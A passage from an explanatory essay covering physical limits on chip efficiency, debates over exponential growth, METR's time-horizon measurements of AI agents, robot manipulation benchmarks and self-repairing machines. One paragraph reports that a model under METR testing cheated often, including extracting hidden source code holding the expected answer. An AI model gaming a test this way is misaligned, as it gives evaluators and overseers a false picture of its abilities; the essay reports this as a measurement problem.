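of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. (Ho and colleagues print 4 × 10⁻²¹, which leaves out the ln 2, but the slip is tiny beside their other uncertainties.) An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 16-bit operation, enough to erase some 250 million bits at Landauer's limit.

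A 250-million-fold improvement in chip efficiency is unrealistic because an operation involves many switches, and a transistor that held its bit with the minimum energy would constantly lose it to random thermal motion. To estimate what is achievable, Ho and colleagues allowed ten to several hundred times Landauer's energy for each reliable switch and between 30 and 3,000 switches for each 4-bit operation, then added the energy for charging the wires. Drawing values at random from these ranges many times gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. Converted to 16 bits, that is about 207 times the H100's efficiency.

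One standard deviation of uncertainty is a factor of five, so the remaining gain could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. A 207-fold gain is 7.7 doublings. These would take about 12 years from the H100's launch in 2022 at the recent rate for NVIDIA's best chips, or about 21 years at the slower rate of one doubling every 2.7 years. The limit therefore matters for forecasts of the 2030s and 2040s, but it can't explain a slowdown today.

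The cost of electricity also limits how far the price of computing can fall. Ho and colleagues compare the $30,000 that an H100 cost in August 2023 with about $3,000 for the electricity to run it for five years. If chips became free, computing would be only eleven times cheaper, because the electricity bill would remain. Efficiency gains could then cut that bill 207-fold. Together, these changes would make computing about 2,300 times cheaper, and growth of 49% a year would reach that limit in roughly nineteen years, assuming that energy prices stay flat.

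All of this applies to chips that, like today's, lose the energy stored in a circuit each time it switches. Landauer's limit applies only to erasing bits, so a reversible computer, which avoids erasing them and recovers most of the energy, could in principle go below it. Ho and colleagues exclude reversible computers because such machines would require a thorough redesign. They also exclude analog, optical and in-memory computing. Anyone who expects growth to continue far beyond their estimate is assuming that a technology of this sort will work.

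### Kurzweil's case that another technology takes over

The history of computing offers some support for that bet. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. They used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Performance per dollar kept rising through every change. Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve, and he expected Moore's law to end by 2019. But he claims that a replacement arrives each time, so the S-curves add up to continued exponential growth.

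He also argues that as a technology nears its limit, the pressure to find another one grows, and that the successor often already exists in some minor use. In a talk published by Edge, he gives the example of vacuum tubes, which engineers kept shrinking until the tubes could no longer maintain the vacuum. By then, transistors were already working in radios. He proposed three-dimensional circuits as the sixth technology.

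Kurzweil's curve bends upwards even on a logarithmic scale. He found doubling times of three years before 1950, two years until 1966 and about one year by 2001. To explain this he used a small model. Let *V* be computing power per dollar, *N* the amount spent on computing and *c* a constant. Better computers help people design still better ones, so *V* grows in proportion to both:

*V*′ = *cNV*

The growth rate of *V* is then *cN*. If spending stays constant, growth is exponential, and if spending grows exponentially, so does the growth rate. All the acceleration in Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns therefore comes from growing spending. The model also assumes that a given effort always produces the same percentage improvement. Bloom and colleagues found that the growth rate stayed roughly constant while research effort rose 18-fold, which is hard to reconcile with that assumption. They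 counted researchers rather than computers, however, so their numbers don't test it directly.

Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain, around 2023. At $30,000, an H100 gave about 3.3 × 10¹³ 16-bit operations per second for each $1,000, which is 600 times less, or about 350 times less after allowing for inflation since 2001. Most of the gap comes from his assumption that brain-like calculations would move to partly analog circuits that did them at least 100 times more cheaply, which did not happen in time. Without that factor, his forecast was off by less than fourfold over 22 years, which is good.

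The sixth technology is late too. Manufacturers stack memory chips, and some put memory on top of processors, but AI chips still do most of their arithmetic in a single layer. Stacking could raise density many times over, but it would not restore Dennard scaling, because every extra layer produces heat that has to escape through the same outer surface.

### Modis's reply

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis argues that natural growth never stays exponential: "There are only S-curves." Successive technologies form a chain of small S-curves, and he thinks the chain as a whole follows a larger S-curve that will also level off.

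Modis also calculated when exponential growth becomes distinguishable from an S-curve. An exponential that matches an S-curve at the start is 15% above it by the time the S-curve reaches 13% of its ceiling. Modis judges that nobody could confuse the two at that point, when a quantity following the S-curve can grow only about sevenfold more.

His own forecasts show how hard it is to predict where growth will level off. In 2012 he expected transistor counts to rise less than eightfold before levelling off in the late 2020s. Intel's largest chip that year had about 3 billion transistors. The H100, released ten years later, had 80 billion, or 26 times as many, although it is a different kind of chip. He also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33% of the population. By 2024 about two-thirds of the world's people were online, according to the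 International Telecommunication Union. The exponential he fitted to a list of historical milestones for comparison did no better, since it implied infinite change by about 2023.

Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, compared two models of growth in transistors per square millimetre, using the densest Fairchild or Intel chip of each year from 1959 to 2013. A series of S-curves fitted the data better than an exponential whose growth rate changed once, even after a penalty for the S-curves' extra parameters. They found six waves of growth. In each, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then barely changed for at least three.

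This result is consistent with both Kurzweil's prediction of the chain and Modis's prediction of pauses, but it doesn't reveal the larger curve. An S-curve can fit past data better than an exponential and still give a poor forecast. The last wave in Burg and Ausubel's fit levels off at about 10 million transistors per square millimetre, but the H100 has about 98 million. To rise from the first figure to the second between 2013 and 2022, density would have to double about every 33 months, the same pace as the later part of the exponential that had fitted worse.

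### Forecasting from past growth

Early data can't settle whether growth will continue or level off, because the growth rate on an S-curve has fallen by only a tenth when the quantity reaches a tenth of its ceiling. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that the logarithm of the cost of a transistor fell by 0.50 a year on average, with random yearly variation of 0.24. With that much variation, it would take about ninety years of data at a constant rate to tell a rate of 0.45 from 0.50 with reasonable confidence. A drop to half the original rate would show up in about four years, but the rate doesn't fall that far until the quantity is halfway to its ceiling.

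Farmer and Lafond tested how well simple extrapolation has worked for 53 technologies. From various past dates, they used the previous few years of data to forecast costs up to twenty years ahead, then compared more than 6,000 forecasts with what happened. Their model assumes a steady average rate of improvement plus random shocks that accumulate, so errors grow with time. It predicted the size of the errors well. They found no significant bias in forecasts up to eleven years ahead, but at longer horizons progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. They had left out 13 technologies that showed no clear improvement, so the test applies to trends already under way.

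For transistors, the method gives a central forecast of a 150-fold fall in cost over ten years, with a 95% range of about 15-fold to 1,500-fold. Extrapolating an exponential is thus a reasonable way to forecast, but a forecast without a tenfold margin on either side is too precise.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues ran a similar test of six proposed laws on 62 technologies. Moore's law, as they define it, is that cost falls exponentially with time. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, is that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's close behind. A law that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the final comparison. In a later test, *How well do experience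 curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Wright's law was again only slightly more accurate, and the two laws' forecasts usually erred in the same direction.

Moore's law and Wright's law are hard to separate because production has usually grown exponentially. If total production doubles every year and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, cost falls by 20% a year, which fits both laws. Their predictions differ once demand stops growing. Suppose a factory has made 100 units in all, 50 of them in the past year, and output then stays at 50 a year. Under Moore's law, cost keeps falling by 20% a year, while under Wright's law the next 20% cut takes two years, the one after that four, and the next eight.

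## Checking whether more computing makes machines more capable

A chip that does twice as many operations per second finishes the same program in half the time, but it can't do anything new until someone writes or trains a program that uses the extra operations. AI developers use the extra operations to train larger models and to run trained models for longer on each question. They also find methods that get better results from the same amount of computing.

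### From operations to ability

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its "loss" measures how wrong the predictions are. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted the loss with

*L* = 1.69 + 406 / *N*^0.34 + 411 / *D*^0.28

Here *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* is the number of tokens, or word pieces, in its training text. Training takes about 6*ND* FLOP, so a hundredfold increase in computing lets *N* and *D* each grow tenfold. The two fractions then shrink to 46% and 52% of their old values, which roughly halves the part of the loss that can fall. The formula predicts loss regularly enough for developers to plan with, but it doesn't give the loss at which a model becomes able to fix a bug.

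The same paper shows that better methods can improve a model without better hardware. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion adjustable values. The team used about the same amount of computing to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on over four times as much text. Chinchilla did better on most tests. Researchers at Epoch AI later estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the computing needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months.

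The computing a model does while answering became important in 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out long working before it answers. Its accuracy on competition mathematics rose roughly with the logarithm of the computing it used, so each equal gain required several times as much computing as the last. People now spend heavily on this kind of computing. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day, at list prices, in October 2026.

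Hardware makes all of this cheaper, but it doesn't supply the text, the ideas or the budget. Measurements are needed to tell whether the combination works.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-developed measure of what AI models can do on a computer is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to the person's working time, not the model's. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

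To time most of the tasks, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the model, and asks them to work quickly. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours. The model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the length of a task, *h* the model's 50% horizon and *β* the steepness of the curve, the predicted chance of success is

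*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Solving this for an 80% chance, as METR (2026) does in a note on its modelling, gives a horizon of *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). When GPT-5 came out, tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that its horizon on METR's first set of tasks was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% but only 25 minutes at 80%. Those values imply a *β* of about 0.8, and the same curve would put the 90% horizon at 9 minutes and the 99% horizon at half a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could spoil the result.

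A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time on average, but its success rate varies among tasks of that length. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of roughly that length and failed every time on another third. Someone who knew which tasks were in the first group could rely on it for those.

### From minutes to at least 16 hours

In January, METR (2026) re-estimated its horizons using a larger set of 228 tasks. The table shows some of the results, with METR's confidence intervals. It also includes the model METR added to its chart in May.

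| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | added May 2026 | at least 16 hours | no reliable upper figure |

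Over the full series from 2019, the horizon doubled every 196 days. Since 2023 it has doubled every 131 days, and since 2024 every 89. (In March, METR corrected a fitting mistake, which lowered recent models' values by up to 20%.)

Horizons that double every 196 days grow 3.6-fold a year, while a doubling time of 89 days means 17-fold growth. Computing for the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, so training computing alone can't easily explain why horizons began to grow faster. A likely reason is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. It works best in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and most of METR's tasks are of that kind.

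The rate also depends on which tasks METR picks. With the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 26 models and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes, so part of the fast growth since 2024 came from gains within the easier range below 30 minutes.

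Errors in the human times seem to affect the trend less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that no person had finished, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves changed much more, rising by 28% to 47% when the failed attempts were counted.

METR labels any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those; the other 26 lengths are estimates. Estimating a 50% horizon also requires tasks that the model fails. When a model succeeds at most of the long tasks, a few different results can change the estimate by many hours.

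Cheating also makes the horizon estimates less certain. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came in November and reported that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. The new set has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential gains on some abilities but weaker results where success takes judgment. METR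 asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. However, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on that kind of work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

### Real work gives shorter horizons

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In OpenAI's figures on its own researchers' work, agents' estimated success rate rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The October figures put the 50% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed half the time, a little under the length of those two-to-four-hour tasks, far below 16 hours.

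But the same figures show rapid progress. In October, agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. So the length of task they could manage at that modest success rate had more than doubled in seven months, which is fairly close to METR's trend.

The technology writer Ramez Naam draws a much less favourable conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He estimates that the length of task agents can complete with 80% success is about 16 minutes for work inside OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and 9 minutes for Google. By his calculation, benchmark trends imply horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, but these are extrapolated from a general capability index rather than measured, so the exact ratios are somewhat uncertain. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from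 June to October than the trend predicted. This is consistent with the gains on longer tasks if agents' ability to attempt hard work is improving faster than their reliability on easy work.

The 80% figure is more relevant to whether a machine can run without people, but it is still low. A process of ten steps, each with an independent 80% chance of success, finishes without an error about 11% of the time. Epoch AI instead tested six models on real tasks from its staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, although two of them led its capability index.

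### Moravec's forecast and his paradox

All of that work happens on a screen. The roboticist Hans Moravec tried to extend the argument to physical skill in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), where he argued that AI improves at the rate researchers get faster computers.

Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. It detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, and each detection takes a computer at least 100 instructions. That comes to a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain should take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second. He expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s.

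They did. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, ten times his figure, and at its 2023 price of $30,000 one of Moravec's brains cost about $3,000. (An arithmetic operation isn't quite the same as an instruction, but the difference is small beside the uncertainty in the brain estimate.)

Robots have developed more slowly than Hans Moravec predicted. In his book *Robot* (1999), he expected general-purpose robots with the mental power of a lizard around 2010, a mouse around 2020, a monkey around 2030 and a human around 2040. He expected the lizard-level machines to do assorted household chores, but the robot people could buy in 2010 was a vacuum cleaner, which does only one chore.

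Moravec had himself described a possible reason for this in *Mind Children* (1988). He observed that it is fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but very hard to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has been refining perception and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years, so those skills are highly optimised and we don't notice how hard they are. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people do it rather badly.

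Moravec's paradox holds up less well for seeing than for physical action. From 2012 onwards, models trained on millions of labelled photographs made image recognition routine, so computing and data together did improve machine perception. A lack of data may explain the remaining difficulty with physical action better than evolution does, because people had already put text and photographs online but had made no comparable record of how hands move.

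### Measures of robot skill

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) comes closest to measuring a time-horizon trend outside software. Its only physical example is self-driving, where the time horizon of Tesla's system doubled about every 20 months. In most of the computer-only domains, it doubled every two to six months. Driving is an odd stand-in for factory or household work, which involves handling objects, while a car mostly has to avoid them. But it shows that fast progress on computer tasks need not carry over to physical ones.

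Tests of robot manipulation are newer and don't share a scale. The BEHAVIOR challenge, which Stanford researchers held with the NeurIPS conference in 2025, set 50 household tasks in a simulated home. The researchers supplied 10,000 human demonstrations averaging about seven minutes each. The winning team scored 26%, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. RoboChallenge tests real robot arms on 30 tabletop tasks. π0.5, a general robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, succeeded in about 43% of attempts there. By January 2026 a Chinese competitor, Spirit v1.5, had just passed 50%.

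Several months of gains on one test are too little data to estimate a doubling time. The scores also can't be converted into METR's units, because a success rate on a fixed set of jobs doesn't show how much longer a job the robot could do. But the best models complete many software tasks that take a professional hours, while robots fail about half the time at jobs such as tidying a table, which most people do in a minute or two without training.

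### Brooks's objections

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has long criticized arguments based on exponential growth. His essay *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017) uses the example of Apple's iPod music player. The storage in a model costing about $400 rose from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007. Ten more years of yearly doubling would have given 160,000 gigabytes, but the top iPhone of 2017 had 256. Growth stopped because customers didn't need to carry more music, not because of any physical limit. The example shows that a trend needs someone to keep paying for it, but it doesn't show that any particular trend will stop.

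In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argues that humanoid robots won't learn to use their hands from video of people working, as companies such as Tesla and Figure hope, because video leaves out touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and he describes an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long to light a match. He says speech and image recognition succeeded because engineers already knew how to capture the right signals and prepare them for learning, but there is no such tradition for touch. If he is right, more computing would let a robot learn more thoroughly from the recordings but would not supply the touch information they lack.

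Brooks's current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in doubts about humanoids. His opponents have larger ones.

Developers of general robot models reply mainly with results. Physical Intelligence reported in 2025 that π0.5 could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen. Later that year its next model, π*0.6, learned from its own attempts as well as from demonstrations. The company says this more than doubled the robot's hourly output on some of the hardest tasks, and that the robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours in a day. The results for both models come from the company's own tests, on tasks it chose.

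There is also a good argument that robots don't need touch. Many of the demonstrations come from people who steer the robot's arms remotely, and they can fold a shirt even though they often feel little or nothing of what the grippers touch. A robot with the same cameras could in principle learn to do anything these operators can do by sight alone. The argument doesn't cover tasks that the operators can't do either, such as finding a key in a pocket, and Brooks's point may be strongest for those tasks.

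Generalist AI, another robotics company, has made the claim most relevant to whether computing helps. It trained models of several sizes on 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation for its GEN-0 system. In November 2025 it reported that the models' errors in predicting the next movement fell along a smooth power law as the data grew, much as language models' errors do in predicting text. If that holds, developers could make robots more skilled by adding data and computing, although predicting a demonstrator's next movement isn't the same as completing the task.

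The supply of data is the harder part. The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg calculated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. GEN-0's recordings, among the largest collections of their kind, total about 31 years. Faster chips don't speed up collecting the rest, because a robot or a person has to perform each movement in real time. Simulation can produce practice much faster, but it models friction and soft materials least accurately where fingers touch objects.

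## Testing claims that robots and chips repair themselves

Repairing a machine usually means reaching a damaged part, removing it and fitting a working one precisely in its place. Robot hands are still poor at this, so most machines called self-repairing use other methods. They carry spare copies of a part, change the way they move, melt cracks shut, or swap modules that engineers designed to detach.

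### Five steps and two questions

A machine that repairs itself has to complete five steps:

1. Detect that something is wrong.
2. Locate the fault.
3. Choose a response.
4. Carry it out.
5. Confirm that the lost function is back.

A car with tyre-pressure sensors does the first two when it picks up a nail, because it registers the falling pressure and shows which wheel is affected. The driver decides whether to pump up the tyre or change it, does the work and checks the result. People don't call such a car self-repairing, but at least one robot described that way does less than the car does.

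*Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* (Frederiksen, 2026) uses "self-repairing" for a robot that talks a person through the repair. Twenty participants each faced a wooden box with ten numbered wires. They told an animated robot face whether the box had a blue or a green sticker, connected the wires it named for that colour, and checked whether a lamp had come on. Nineteen succeeded. The robot did only the third step, and it did so by choosing from instructions that people had written. Such a guide could still be useful, and the paper defines the term openly.

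A machine that completes all five steps may still depend on people for its parts. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (Turyshev, 2026) counts repair parts, tools and electricity among the supplies that somebody has to provide for a settlement in space.

The faults a test leaves out also matter. The sealant in a self-sealing tyre closes a nail hole but not a gash in the sidewall, so a tyre tested only with nails would pass every time.

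Repairs must also meet Turyshev's condition that the time to detect a fault, isolate it and restore function is shorter than the time the reserves last. Suppose a pump fails and the tank behind it holds six hours of water. If finding the fault takes five hours and repairing it takes two, the repair finishes an hour after the tank is empty.

Among the five steps, engineers have automated diagnosis much further than the physical work. *Efficient task and path planning for maintenance automation using a robot system* (Friedrich, Csiszar and colleagues, 2025) describes extensive work on automatic fault diagnosis but a "technology gap" in systems that restore the machine afterwards. That description dates from 2017, and later examples suggest that the gap has narrowed only for machines designed to allow a particular repair.

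### Hiding faults with spare copies

The oldest method doesn't repair anything. It runs several copies of a machine and goes with the majority. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, calculated how much this helps. Suppose each of three copies gives a wrong answer with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the device that counts the votes fails with probability *v*. The chance that the final answer is wrong is then

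*p*\* = *v* + (1 − 2*v*)(3*p*² − 2*p*³)

If each copy is wrong 1% of the time and the voter is perfect, the final answer is wrong about 0.03% of the time. But if the voter is also wrong 1% of the time, the final answer is wrong about 1.03% of the time, slightly more often than with one copy and no voter.

In a large machine, the result of each vote feeds into further votes. Von Neumann showed that errors stay under control only if each component fails less than one time in six. Above that rate, the final answer approaches a random guess.

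Staying under control can also be very expensive. He took a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each acting once every 5 microseconds, and asked for only one error every eight hours. If each basic part failed 0.5% of the time, his method needed about 14,000 copies of every line in the machine. He called this impractical for the technology of the day. The method became practical because parts became so reliable that three copies are often enough, as in some spacecraft computers. (Data centres apply the same idea to whole computers.)

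When redundant computers vote on a result, the majority can hide a fault in one of them but doesn't repair it, so the protection weakens as computers fail. Suppose a computer fails permanently after 1,000 hours on average, with the same risk in every hour. On a 100-hour flight, a single computer has a 9.5% chance of failing, while three with a perfect voter have only a 2.5% chance of losing a working majority. But if nobody replaces the failed computers, the three keep a working majority for only 833 hours on average, less than a single computer lasts. Spare copies are therefore most useful for keeping a system running until it can be repaired.

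Computer memory does repair one kind of fault. The computer scientist Péter Gács (1986), who built on von Neumann's work, pointed out that stored information decays during a computation, so a machine has to maintain it actively. Servers commonly store eight check bits with every 64 bits of data. Each check bit records whether a group of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. If a stray particle flips one bit, the pattern of failed checks shows which one. The memory controller can then write the correct value back, which completes all five steps without a person.

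If the memory cell itself is broken, the same code only masks the fault. The controller works out the right value each time, but the code cannot correct a second error in the same group. Many memory chips therefore have spare rows. Once a test finds a bad row, the chip uses a spare in its place, which restores full function until the spares run out. The manufacturer supplied those rows, and they don't help if the chip loses power or its connection to the rest of the computer.

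### Working around damage

A robot can't easily carry three copies of every leg. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson, then at Cornell University, demonstrated a four-legged robot that worked out how its body had changed and found another way to walk.

The robot had eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors. It made a random movement and recorded how its body tilted, and its software then produced 15 models of its body that might explain the readings. Next, the software searched for the movement for which the models' predictions differed most, since trying that movement would rule out the most candidates. After 16 such movements, the software used the best model to plan a walk in simulation. When the lower part of one leg came off, the robot repeated the process, inferred that the leg was shorter and switched to a different gait. The method identified the body correctly more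 often than 16 random movements did.

The small number of movements was the main advance. Bongard told Scientific American that earlier robots might have needed hundreds of thousands of trials, during which a planetary rover could damage itself further or fall off a cliff.

The researchers had narrowed the problem a good deal, however. They programmed the software to treat the body as a flat arrangement of eight limbs. After the damage, it could change only the lengths of those limbs in its model, so it could not represent a jammed motor. The researchers also set the goal of moving forward.

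In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Antoine Cully and colleagues describe a six-legged robot that learns to walk again after damage without identifying which leg is broken. The robot carries a map of thousands of possible gaits and how well each should work. A computer prepares the map in advance by simulating the undamaged robot. After damage, the robot tries a promising gait, measures the result and uses it to choose the next one. It finds a working gait in less than two minutes.

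This method has an advantage over a list of planned responses because nobody has to foresee the damage. But *Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control* (2016) points out that the method starts only after the damage, and that the robot may walk badly during its first trials. The paper instead proposes a gait that works reasonably well on average across many possible injuries, which the robot can use until it finds a better one. The researchers limited damage to the rear two legs to keep the number of trials on the real robot manageable, so their result provides little evidence about damage elsewhere.

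Learning methods for robots also tended to need someone to return the robot to its starting point after each trial. Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret removed that step in *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (2016). Without human help, and while continuing their task, the robots recovered most of their ability to move among obstacles. Research on new gaits for damaged robots continues, as in *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (2025).

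Some chips adapt in a similar way. In 2013, engineers at the California Institute of Technology described "self-healing" amplifiers for high-frequency radio signals. Sensors on the chip measured its temperature, current, voltage and output power, and a small on-chip processor adjusted the circuit to get the best performance. When the team destroyed some of the transistors with a laser, the chip found new settings in less than a second.

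These are all workarounds, because the leg is still broken and the transistors are still burnt. A workaround has the great practical advantage of needing no spare parts or tools. But while a six-legged robot can often walk on five legs, a humanoid that loses a leg has no other way to walk.

### Materials that heal

Healing does reverse the damage. In 2022 another group at Cornell demonstrated a soft, four-legged, starfish-shaped robot with light-carrying fibres in its body. A cut changes how much light passes through a fibre, which lets the robot locate the damage. The fibres are made of a rubbery polymer whose cut surfaces bond again at room temperature. When the researchers punctured a leg, each cut closed in about a minute, and the robot could also change its gait in response.

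This machine comes close to passing the whole test when it is punctured. It senses the damage, the material closes the cut, and the returning light shows that the sensor works again. The machine doesn't have to choose a response, because the polymer has only one. The researchers supplied the material and caused the damage. The material does not recover well from burns and cannot replace a piece that has fallen off.

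*VSL-Skin* (2026) extends the idea to stiffer parts. It describes a robot skin made of small cells containing a metal that melts at a low temperature. Heating a cell softens it, so the robot can bend there, and cooling makes it stiff again. If an overload cracks the metal inside a cell, melting and cooling the metal once restores the cell completely. The paper suggests making some cells deliberately weak, so that they break before more expensive parts do.

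The same skin can heal only some damage. When the researchers broke four cells more seriously, the skin did not repair itself. The repair consisted of trimming away the damaged cells, gluing the edges together and fitting the skin back on a robot arm. Even a cracked cell heals only if something detects the crack and turns on the heat.

*How Self-healing Materials Could Make Robots More Resilient* (Dam, 2026) also gives the examples of artificial tendons containing liquid metal and grippers that respond to heat. Grippers, tendons and skins are sensible places to start because they take many of the impacts. But a robot also depends on gears, bearings, motor windings and circuit boards, which work only when different materials are arranged precisely. Melting a worn gear would destroy the shape it needs to function.

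### Swapping modules

The usual way to repair parts like these is to replace them. Replacement is easier for a robot when its whole body consists of identical modules that connect without screws or cables. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science Advances* in 2025, describes robots made of such modules. These robots grow and mend by taking in parts from their surroundings or from other robots.

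Each module, called a Truss Link, is a bar that weighs 280 grams and can extend from 28 to 43 centimetres. Magnets at its ends attach to other links at almost any angle. Six links can form a tetrahedron, a pyramid with a triangular base. A seventh can serve as a walking stick, which makes the tetrahedron about two-thirds faster on a slope.

The repair experiment tested what happens when the walking stick runs out of power. A link whose battery falls too low contracts and detaches from its neighbours. The tetrahedron first attached to a fresh link on the ground. The dead link then dropped off and rolled away. The tetrahedron toppled twice to get into position, picked up the replacement and moved off. The sequence took a little over six minutes.

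The robot did recover its function, using parts that it moved itself. But a human operator controlled the links from a keyboard in all the physical experiments. The researchers also supplied the replacement link and the slope that the robot needed to pick it up. The fault was easy to handle because a dead link detached on its own. A link that jammed while still attached to its neighbours would be a much harder test.

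In a second experiment, the team let structures fall off a 30-centimetre ledge, which broke the magnetic connections but left the links undamaged. An operator then tried to reassemble them. Some attempts succeeded, including one in which a six-link robot broke in half and rejoined after several minutes of manoeuvring. Several others failed, some because links rolled out of reach.

Wyder and colleagues define robot metabolism as growth without active physical help from anything outside except other robots made of the same parts. Their robots meet that definition because the operator steered them from a keyboard and never touched them. But the definition doesn't require the robot to decide anything, so meeting it isn't enough for self-repair. The steering shows that the robots' bodies can make the necessary movements, and a program could in principle give the same commands. The team plans to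 train one in simulation.

This may not be quick. The operator and the team managed one difficult step, folding a flat shape into a tetrahedron, only after adjusting the test track repeatedly over 37 attempts. No tetrahedron formed in 2,000 simulated runs with random commands, although a trained program should do much better than chance. *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same laboratory's robots still had a human operator when they assembled copies of themselves from spare modules.

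Research on planning such moves is further along than research on carrying them out. *Stress-Sharing for Decentralized Fault Repair in Modular Spacecraft* (2026) cites a proof that suitable modules can rearrange themselves into any shape using a fixed number of extra modules. It also reviews methods that move a gap through the body until a spare can fill it, but describes the classical approaches as poorly suited to spacecraft.

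Cost is another obstacle to modular repair. The materials for one Truss Link cost more than $200, and a robot made of seven links can do little except crawl. Making every part detachable also adds weight and expense that a purpose-built machine avoids. Modular repair therefore makes most sense where a technician can't go, or where a few modules fail much more often than the rest.

### Battery swaps and repair vans

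Humanoids now on sale do exchange one module, the battery. MixNews reports a claim by the Chinese manufacturer UBTECH that its Walker S2 can change its own battery in about three minutes. The robot has two batteries, so one keeps it running while it replaces the other with a charged one from a station.

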